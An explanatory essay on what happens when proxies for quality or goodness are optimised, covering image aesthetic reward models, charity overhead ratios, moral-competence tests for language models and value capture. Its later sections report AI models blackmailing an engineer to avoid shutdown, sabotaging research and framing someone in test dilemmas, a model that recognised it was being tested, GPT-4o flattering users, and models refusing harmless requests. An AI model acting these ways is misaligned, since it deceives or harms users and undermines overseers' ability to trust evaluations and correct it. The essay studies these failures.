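|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
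| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did about as well as random guessing. The Aesthetic Score did worse, and random guessing would do that badly only about one time in a hundred. GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score, presumably because a bent racket can still be recognised as a racket.

The colours seem to be a causal failure that became an extremal one. Vividness is a sign of a picture people like, but the generator increased it directly, eventually far beyond the range people like. The broken objects seem closer to the partial measures in Neth's argument, since the measure left out whether objects were intact. Neither failure was adversarial, because the generator had no aims of its own.

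### Why an outside benchmark still improved

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each picture's consistency with the prompt, its realism and its aesthetic quality. The overall score gives these weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The results for HPS are harder to square with a story of simple decline:

| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall |
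|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Small, trained on HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Small, HPS and artefact penalty | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Large, before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Large, trained on HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Large, HPS and artefact penalty | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Training the small version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised every WISE score, including realism. Training the large version raised only aesthetic quality, and the overall score fell slightly. Their different starting points may explain this, since in Neth's example maximising one feature helps only someone who starts with little. The small generator's pictures were poor enough that almost any training towards what people like could have improved them. Two generators are too few to establish this explanation, but it would be easy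 to test on others.

The remaining rows show the results after Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, a penalty for flaws. It is computed by prompting a vision-language model with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so a picture given 20 per cent for "yes" and 60 per cent for "no" scores 0.75. An automatic procedure had used only about 200 images to rewrite the question until it separated good examples from bad ones. ArtifactReward was higher for the flawless image in 161 of the 202 pairs.

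Adding the penalty to HPS raised realism considerably in both generators but lowered the rating for aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, the pictures may be no less beautiful, because GPT-4o may have been rating saturated pictures higher. The drop appeared mainly when HPS was part of the reward. When they added the penalty to GDino, the aesthetic rating rose at least slightly.

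Most of this evidence concerns proxies. People identified the flawed images in the 202 pairs, a direct check on one thing that matters. But a language model supplied the WISE ratings, and no panel of viewers was asked how beautiful the pictures were.

### A rising aesthetic score

The clearest curve of divergence comes from *MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a cautious way of training image generators. The method leaves a picture alone if it already scores in the top quarter for its prompt. Otherwise, it changes the picture only when the gain in score is large enough to justify the size of the change. *MEND* tested this method on the LAION predictor, which earlier researchers had found easy to over-optimise.

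They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 200 updates and measured it during training. Higher numbers are better in every column. Diversity is how much the pictures for a single prompt differ from one another.

| Updates | Aesthetic score (trained) | CLIPScore | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.16 | 0.239 | −0.49 | 20.62 | −6.58 | 0.568 |
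| 50 | 8.84 | 0.155 | −0.84 | 19.90 | −5.90 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 9.35 | 0.123 | −1.27 | 18.91 | −6.28 | 0.198 |
| 150 | 9.53 | 0.107 | −1.48 | 18.58 | −6.76 | 0.185 |
| 200 | 9.66 | 0.099 | −1.56 | 18.43 | −6.71 | 0.192 |

Most of the gain in aesthetic score came in the first 50 updates, and so did most of the fall in CLIPScore and nearly all the loss of diversity. ImageReward and PickScore fell mostly later. Over the first 50 updates, ImageReward fell by about 0.1 for each point gained in aesthetic score. Over the next 150, it fell by about 0.9 per point. PickScore's fall per point also grew about ninefold. This pattern of growing losses for each further gain matches Neth's model.

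The mechanism is extremal because optimisation pushed the scores into a range where the predictor had been trained on very few pictures. After 50 updates the generator's pictures averaged 8.84, well above the median even for Cortès's street scenes. The method's caution did not prevent this because the method evaluated every change with the same faulty score.

HPSv3 improved at first and finished only slightly below where it began, so Saini and colleagues overstate the result when they write that every other measure collapsed. The other declines are also hard to interpret as a loss of beauty. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 all take the prompt into account. A generator that ignored the prompt and made beautiful pictures would score badly on all four. The table therefore shows clearly that the pictures stopped matching their prompts,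 but only suggests that they became worse to look at.

Training on PickScore, by contrast, raised every held-out score. After 200 updates, PickScore itself had risen from 20.62 to 23.78, and the aesthetic score had reached 6.22. But Saini and colleagues had started with guidance switched off. Guidance is a common setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely, and with it on, the untrained generator already scored 0.87 on ImageReward and 2.85 on HPSv3, not far below the 1.04 and 3.34 it reached through training. Much of the improvement may have been recovery from a poor starting point. Diversity also fell by more than half, to 0.238.

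This also happens with scores that don't measure beauty. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only on CLIP's score for matching the prompt. After 400 steps that score had risen by 7.3 per cent, while two scores for human preference had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. None of the three had changed noticeably at 100 steps, so a check at that point would have found nothing wrong. When Ba and colleagues asked people to compare pictures, they chose those from the paper's improved method nearly 80 per cent of the time. That comparison tested the remedy, whereas the decline under CLIP was measured only with other scores.

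### Raising the score without leaving the ordinary range

If pictures go wrong because optimisation takes them outside the range where the score is reliable, keeping them inside it should help. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) tested this in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. To raise the aesthetic score of pictures of animals, they left the generator unchanged and spent 500 steps adjusting the random noise from which it makes each picture.

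When the noise could change freely, the aesthetic score rose while the held-out scores, ImageReward and HPSv2, steadily fell, and the animals began to look cartoonish. The altered noise no longer resembled the noise the generator had learned to work with. Hwang and colleagues then penalised noise that stopped looking random in the spread of its values or in its patterns. The aesthetic score went higher still, and the held-out scores did not show the same decline.

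Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, applied a similar idea at every step of making a picture. Their method beat a rival method's best aesthetic score with a twentieth of the computation, and they report no loss of image quality. So an aesthetic score can rise without held-out scores falling. How far it can safely rise depends partly on the method used to raise it, which can't be identified from the score alone. Both papers judge quality largely by other trained scores, which could share any faults that remain in the aesthetic one.

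### Asking for an ugly picture

All these experiments assume that people want attractive pictures. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) considered cases where they don't. An artist may ask for clashing colours, heavy blur or a frightening face, and a score for general appeal could then be lower because the picture includes them.

Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as bad lighting or a gloomy mood, to each one. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The researchers then checked which picture the scoring models rated higher when given the rewritten caption. A large language model had already decided which picture fitted that caption better, and its judgements agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement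 and 0 is chance agreement).

HPSv3 gave the higher score to the better-fitting picture only 38 per cent of the time. BLIP, a model that matches images to text and wasn't trained on people's preferences, did so 97 per cent of the time. BLIP is an older and simpler model, so the caption can't have been too hard to understand. Among the other preference models, HPSv2.1 was right 57 per cent of the time, ImageReward 76 per cent, and PickScore 85 per cent, which was as good as GPT-5.

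HPSv3's training data may have made the problem worse. It includes only pairs of images on which raters agreed with more than 95 per cent confidence. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removes pictures on which tastes differ.

Real art also scored badly. About 10,000 paintings had an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, which would put them tenth out of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators, though the comparison is rough because the leaderboard uses different prompts. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while AI pictures made to look attractive often score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues checked that the captions weren't at fault. BLIP gave the paintings 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled captions.

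Another test used 2,928 photographs whose makers had apparently chosen to use blur, grain or extreme exposure. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.90 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the blur or grain.

These are tests of a score, and what matters more for users is whether training on such scores changes what a generator will draw. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral descriptions of people and added a single word for an emotion to each. BLIP then rated how well the face showed that emotion, from 0 to 1:

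| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flux Dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Flux Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

DanceFlux is Flux Dev trained further on HPSv2.1 and a score for matching the prompt. The training made its happy faces happier and nearly halved its score for anger. When the prompt asked for a negative emotion, it usually drew a neutral or even a cheerful face. It may still be able to draw anger if the prompt emphasises it, since the test mentioned the emotion only once, but a user who asks for an angry man and gets a calm one is still worse off.

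Training on taste doesn't have to have this effect. Flux Krea's developers trained it to suit their own preferences instead of a general average, and it followed the unpretty prompts best of the Flux models. But it also started from a rawer version of the generator and had lighter training, so the developers' choice of taste may not be the reason. Guo and colleagues also compared three generators with their versions from before aesthetic training. Two had become significantly worse at following the unpretty prompts, but the third, which was trained on PickScore, had not.

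This is another extremal failure, but here the request is outside the ordinary range, rather than the picture. Most people who ask for a picture want an attractive one, so attractiveness is normally a good sign that a picture will satisfy them, but not when someone asks for an unattractive one. The target was giving users what they asked for. The caption experiment measured this with a judge that people had checked, while the face experiment used only BLIP's score, which is another proxy.

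### Whether pleasing the majority is a reasonable default

Guo and colleagues address the objections that these unpretty qualities are mostly technical flaws, and that a company may reasonably build a product to please most of its users. They answer that mood, brightness and realism are choices, and that only lack of clarity could pass for a flaw, though photographers also blur pictures on purpose. They also argue that a minority shouldn't have to give up what it wants for the majority's sake, and that users who keep getting prettier pictures than they asked for may come to think their own taste was wrong. They call this *reversed alignment*, because users end up adjusting to the model.

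The reply is right about requests that don't specify a style. If someone types "a dog in a park", a generator has to choose one, and the style most people like is a sensible guess. The reply is a much weaker defence of ignoring an explicit instruction, such as a request for harsh light and an angry face, because the user has already chosen.

The majority probably doesn't have to give anything up, either. Google's Nano Banana followed the unpretty prompts far better than the other generators and, according to Guo and colleagues, still makes conventionally attractive pictures when people want them. That supports their case for wider range but weakens their charge that aesthetic training amounts to "aesthetic authoritarianism", since a user frustrated by one generator can switch to another. The charge would be stronger if every generator had trained on the same score. Reversed alignment is still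 a conjecture, because their experiments measured pictures and scoring models, not whether users' tastes shift.

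## What happened when measures of goodness were optimised

Few donors can see what a charity does with their money, so many judge it by its *overhead ratio*, the share of its spending that goes on administration and fundraising instead of programmes. A low ratio looks virtuous because it suggests that the staff are not living well at the donors' expense, and a very high one can expose a fraud. The ratio is also easy to calculate, because large American charities report the figures in their tax returns.

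The ratio does not measure how much good the programmes do. Suppose two charities each spend $10,000. The first spends 10 per cent on overhead, and every $100 of the rest helps one person, so it helps 90 people. The second spends 30 per cent on overhead, including a researcher to find out which of its methods work. Every $50 of the rest helps one person, so it helps 140. A donor who compares the ratios will choose the first.

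### What charities did about their overhead

*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009), by Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, who advised charities as consultants, describes how funders expect charities to run on less overhead than they need. Charities respond by spending too little on things such as computers and staff training, and by reporting less overhead than they have. Funders then see low figures that match their expectations, and continue to expect too little overhead.

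Gregory and Howard cite a study of American tax returns in which more than a third of charities reported no fundraising costs. They also describe four youth organisations that reported overhead of 13 to 22 per cent when the true figures were 17 to 35 per cent. A charity that underreports these costs, like the British officials who moved spending from one category to another, makes the figure less informative without necessarily changing its work.

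Underspending can do more damage, since a charity with broken computers can't track which programmes succeed. The harm depends on where the charity starts, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Cutting overhead gives a wasteful charity more to spend on its programmes, but a charity that already runs on very little loses staff and equipment that its programmes depend on. Gregory and Howard thought many charities were already running on very little, but they relied heavily on cases from consulting and did not compare how much good charities did before and after cutting overhead. Their evidence of misreporting is therefore stronger than their evidence that people received less help.

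Donors' dislike of overhead is better documented. *Avoiding Overhead Aversion in Charity* (Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy, 2014) reports a field experiment in which a charity wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes. A quarter received an ordinary appeal. The rest were told that a private donor's gift would provide seed money, match new donations or cover the campaign's overhead, depending on the letter. When the gift covered the overhead, 8.55 per cent of people donated, compared with 4.75 per cent for seed money and 4.41 per cent for matching. The overhead letter raised $23,120 and the ordinary one $8,040.

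Donors cared who paid for the overhead, which suggests they didn't treat it purely as a sign of bad management. Gneezy and colleagues concluded that people want their own money to go directly to the cause. If so, giving donors a better measure of what charities achieve might not relieve the pressure to keep overhead low, because some donors aren't using the ratio to judge the charity. The experiment measured donations, so it doesn't show whether the charities that attracted more money did more good with it.

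### Giving the right answer for the right reason

Developers of AI systems would also like a test of goodness, and they can optimise for it more directly, by training a model to score well on it. Most existing tests measure *moral performance*, which is how well a model gives morally acceptable answers. *Moral competence* is the ability to give those answers because of morally relevant considerations.

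Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues applied this distinction to AI in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Nature published in February 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they took it from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. Haas and colleagues argue that good answers alone can't establish competence because of the *facsimile problem*, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Large models' training data probably includes most of the published moral tests and much commentary on them, so a high score could mean as little as the scores of the Texarkana pupils whose teachers had taught them the answers, even if no developer meant to cheat.

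The philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, discussed possible remedies with UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. He suggested that testers write questions no model has seen, then change both details that should affect the answer and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. He also suggested varying the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short written reply.

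A model's reasons matter even when its answers are good, because nobody can test every situation in which people will use it. Haas and colleagues think that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will go on performing well. Sibley's imaginary critic, who called vases delicate by following rules, could similarly misjudge a vase that didn't fit the usual pattern. May doubts that any current system is morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

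*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025, shows how far the tests in use fell short of this. In 66 of the papers, the test was a fixed set of cases that later models could have seen in training. All but one required verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgements with a reference answer, usually supplied by experts or online workers. Only 33 required the model to justify its verdict, and none investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict.

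Almost all the tests also described cases in a few sentences that mentioned little except the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1 per cent. They call the untested ability *moral sensitivity*, which means picking out the facts that matter in a situation. They also object to reference answers, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would prefer to check whether a model's verdicts are within the range of reasonable views, whether it justifies them well and whether it treats similar cases alike.

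### When the relevant facts were harder to find

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested the moral sensitivity of six language models in two experiments. The models, released between 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 cases from published datasets. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted each one, explained why it mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

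Every model did at least as well as the human respondents on all five tasks. GPT-4o had the largest lead at identifying relevant features. By the usual formula for paired choices, its lead corresponds to beating the human answer about 58 per cent of the time.

In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 cases that had never been published and removed wording that hinted at a moral problem. According to the 2025 preprint, they also deliberately included irrelevant information. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Their scores correspond to winning about 41, 45 and 47 per cent of comparisons with the human answer. The other three models did about as well as people, and no model was significantly worse than people at giving reasons or drawing a conclusion.

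The change in ranking supports the suspicion that published tests had overstated how good some models were, but it doesn't identify the cause. Besides being unpublished, the new cases differed from the old ones in wording and in the amount of irrelevant detail, and different people wrote and judged the answers. The comparison was also harder on the models, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but only the first answer from each model.

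It is also unclear what the judges' ratings measured. In the second experiment, the judges didn't rate professional moral philosophers above the public on any task. Philosophers may be no better at thinking about everyday problems, or people comparing two answers may reward something other than good thinking, such as a clear style. In the second case, the experiment measured how persuasive the answers were. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the results.

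### What newer models can do

Models have done better in later tests. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave 1,000 short cases to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated conversation. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

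The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. A much smaller and older model often scored near or below 0.61, so the method could detect at least some failures. The irrelevant material often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

This test needs no human judges or reference answers, but only because it measures something narrower. A model that gave the same vague list for every version of a case would get a perfect score. The test could also miss a single serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, then drops the most important one after the irrelevant material is added. If the other nine each match at 0.86 and the missing one matches its nearest substitute at only 0.60, the average is still 0.83.

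A model that can name the relevant features of a case may still not act on them. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, asked models to choose between two actions after reading a short, irrelevant story. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. The drop averaged more than 30 per cent, even in cases with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, was often unaffected. The large drop may therefore be mainly a weakness of small models, but Shaw and colleagues tested only one large model.

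The same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did well on a different test. MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, scores models' moral analyses against criteria written by philosophers, and the best models had scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that the criteria were at fault, so they asked models to write criteria as the philosophers had done. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, and Llama's covered 81 per cent. So a model can list most of what philosophers consider relevant to a dilemma, even though an unpleasant story can change its choice in a simple one.

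Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check the philosophers' 11,450 criteria against MoReBench's requirement that a criterion should not be tied to one line of argument. After a review by another model, 44 per cent of the criteria were changed. Under the revised criteria, the same answers from 13 models scored an average of 89.3, up from 70.9. A developer who took the original score as a measure of moral reasoning would have been misled by the wording of the criteria.

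But the new score isn't clearly better. More general criteria are easier to meet, and the two models that revised the criteria were among the 13 being scored. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, close to the highest score of 91.8. Either small models reason about morality nearly as well as large ones, or the revised test doesn't measure the difference. The second explanation is at least as plausible, given how easily small models' choices changed in the experiment with irrelevant stories.

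Seth Lazar, who co-wrote both the pessimistic and the optimistic papers, has changed his mind about the first result. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he calls the original set of 12 cases too small and thinks that the best models now identify the relevant features of written cases better than people do. He distinguishes this *analytical* competence from *practical* competence, the disposition to act on the reasons one recognises, and points out that people who want to behave better don't usually start by getting a doctorate in moral philosophy.

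### A model that learned to please

A moral test only describes a model until a developer trains the model to do well on that test or a similar one. The best-known failure of such training involved users' approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI's own account, says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

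OpenAI had trained the update with several reward signals, including a new one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal was a reasonable proxy for a helpful answer. But people also tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

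This is mostly the causal mechanism. People approve of helpful answers, but they also approve of agreement, so training for approval can increase agreement without making the answers more helpful. If someone asks whether to stop taking their medicine, an agreeable answer may be much worse for them than an unwelcome one.

The checks before release had the same fault as the reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it also measured approval. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is its belief about its own training, and it did not publish an experiment that removed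 only the new signal. Its account of the failed checks is easier to accept, because OpenAI had little reason to invent them.

Developers can also train models to refuse too much. Refusing a harmful request is a sign of good conduct, but Lazar describes a study of requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, where helping would have hurt nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these at almost the same high rate as requests they should have refused. The Grok models made the opposite mistake and helped with many harmful requests too, while Claude and Gemini were somewhat better at telling the cases apart. Lazar blames OpenAI's written rules for its models, but infers this from differences between companies, which also train their models differently in many other ways.

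### Training on the test and training on reasons

The most informative experiment on training towards a measure of good behaviour comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The main score was the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

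They began by training on the test, or something very close to it. They generated thousands of dilemmas with the same structure and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which an AI did not take the unethical option. Then they tried training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation. A third set of examples was quite different. In these a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI had no opportunity to misbehave itself. The sizes are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process:

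| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first set showed an AI behaving well in a situation very similar to the test, but the rate fell by only a third. Adding the reasons lowered it much more. The advice did as well as the largest set of dilemmas but used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

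The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote each piece of advice, compared it with the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote it to fit better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so unrevised advice helped very little. They also tried choosing the examples of good behaviour in test-like dilemmas by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in its ordinary training. This worked even worse than removing the examples in which the AI misbehaved. They think the model's scores were a poor proxy for good behaviour in such dilemmas.

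Judged on the three tests alone, training on the largest set of dilemmas and training on the advice would have looked equally good. To distinguish them, Kutasov and colleagues used automated audits to check for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in an older version of the audits.

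Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call this direct method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. A developer who used it and checked only the original test would have less reason to worry about a model that was not much safer.

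### Whether goodness can be trained through measures

Training the model to behave well on the test mostly improved its behaviour on the test. Training on ethical advice improved its behaviour in situations unlike the training, according to audits that the training did not target. Someone who believes that no measure can be used to make a model good could cite the first finding, but the second is evidence against the strongest version of that view. Nobody would have known which method worked without the tests and audits.

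The method still relied on measures. Kutasov and colleagues compared many sets of examples by their scores on the three tests, and this mild selection probably made the best score a little too high. The rewriting also moved each response closer to the constitution. A written statement of good conduct covers much more than a rate of blackmail, but it is still a company's proxy for goodness, and it could be incomplete or wrong. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that training on explained reasons can make a model follow such a statement in a wider range of situations than training on examples of correct behaviour alone. Whether following the statement would be good is a separate question, of the kind Moore raised.

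It also leaves the facsimile problem unsolved. The "reasons" in these examples were explanations the AI gave to the user, and the model may have learned to produce good explanations and good behaviour without the explanations causing the behaviour. This may not matter to someone who only wants the model not to blackmail people, as long as the improvement lasts in new situations.

The audits might also be wrong about new situations. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0 per cent misaligned in Anthropic's tests, but had recognised when it was being tested. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have been specific to tests, which would be a problem for any audit that a model can recognise. In a report on using AI agents to reduce such failures, Anthropic concedes that these kinds of evaluations are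 "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

Other evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success with a similar idea. OpenAI's model did about as well on realistic tests after training on documents about well-behaved AIs as it did after training on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and OpenAI's result does not cover training on ethical advice, Anthropic's most efficient method.

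Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about the constitution may learn to recite it perfectly without internalising it. Questions about the constitution would then test only the model's memory, so a developer would have to watch how the model behaves in new situations to find out whether the training had worked.

Lazar suggests that the effects of alignment training might be narrow because training gives a model a consistent character only near the examples it learned from. Elsewhere, the model may fall back on the jumble of personalities in the text it first learned to predict. He and two colleagues asked models to choose repeatedly between pairs of statements, making one statement gradually better or worse to see whether the choices changed accordingly. The choices were more coherent on subjects close to what alignment training covers than on subjects further away.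 Lazar had not yet tested his explanation for this difference. If it is right, a developer would need to check a model's behaviour furthest from its training, where it is hardest to know in advance what to look for.

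## When people adopt the measure as the value

Neth's model holds the target fixed, so someone who maximises happiness at the expense of beauty can see afterwards that the total has fallen. But people who pursue a number for long enough may stop caring about whatever it omits, and then they would see no loss. When the total in Neth's example falls from 6 to 4.25, someone who has come to value only happiness sees a rise from 3 to 4.25.

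### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who toured Europe with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen defines value capture as starting with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter a simplified version of some value in their surroundings, often a number, and it comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their own circumstances. It still counts as capture if they agreed to it, as many people do when they buy a Fitbit for motivation. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that the simplified version can come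 from a technology as well as from an institution, so a program that scores photographs could supply it.

Using a number does not by itself amount to value capture. Someone who feels stiff and clumsy after too many hours at a laptop might aim for a daily step count, then ask after a few months whether their body works any better. If it doesn't, they can drop the goal. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy, because the person still relies on their fuller idea of health to decide what to do with the step count.

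Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants visited schools, read about their missions and thought about what they wanted from a legal education. Some schools trained corporate lawyers, while others served their local communities. Once the rankings appeared, a school that kept an unusual mission dropped in rank and lost applicants and donations, and most schools with such missions gave them up.

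The schools may have been responding to incentives without changing their values. Most applicants, however, seemed to care about the rankings themselves and to assume that they should go to the highest-ranked school they could. This is harder to establish than the change in the schools, because employers also look at rankings, which gives even applicants who don't care about them a reason to follow them. That complication doesn't arise with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report on how much it oversimplified. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very eager to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it.

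Capture can also leave people's stated values unchanged. An academic may still say that truth and understanding are what matter, but judge each article by its citations and write the next one accordingly. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. The owner of the photography site would be an example if they still talked about beauty but judged each day's front page by its average score.

### Why a rising number is no defence

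Nguyen took up rock climbing and at first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, as most new climbers do, but felt miserable and inadequate. Nguyen then started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as possible, and came home from climbing trips happy. The difficulty scale was a bad goal for Nguyen but not for everyone, since other climbers do well with it.

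Nguyen's argument against value capture draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that people find out which specific goals suit them by living with those goals and noticing whether they feel interested or bored. People who adopt a metric exactly as they find it give up this chance to adjust their goals. Their numbers may improve every month while they do worse than they would have with a goal that suited them. This objection doesn't depend on whether the value came from outside, as most values do, or whether anyone consented to it.

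A better metric wouldn't solve the problem, because the features that make a metric useful to a large institution also make it hard to tailor. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. Distant officials could administer acres much more easily because an acre is the same size everywhere, but an acre may not feed a family. Beauty scores are like acres. Two strangers can compare an 8.7 with a 7.9 without knowing each other's taste, because the score doesn't depend on either person's taste.

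Nguyen claims that value capture has a downside people tend to overlook, not that it is always wrong. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what, since proxies also help people make decisions. Nguyen answers that people flourish less, which brings back a fixed target at a higher level. Someone's idea of what makes climbing worthwhile can change, but how well their life goes is still the standard for judging the change.

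That standard is hard to apply. Nguyen observes in a footnote that people captured by a metric can be wholehearted and energetic, like a businessperson who cares only about money. If so, someone who isn't bored may still be captured, and showing that they are worse off would require knowing how their life would have gone with values that fit them better. The argument gives people a good reason to keep adjusting their values, but it is hard to use it to identify those whom a metric has harmed.

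### Mistaking the measure for the thing

Managers tend to make a related mistake, acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation*. For example, managers who use a survey to track customer satisfaction may come to treat the survey score as customer satisfaction. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when they paid people on a single measure of a goal than when they paid them on several.

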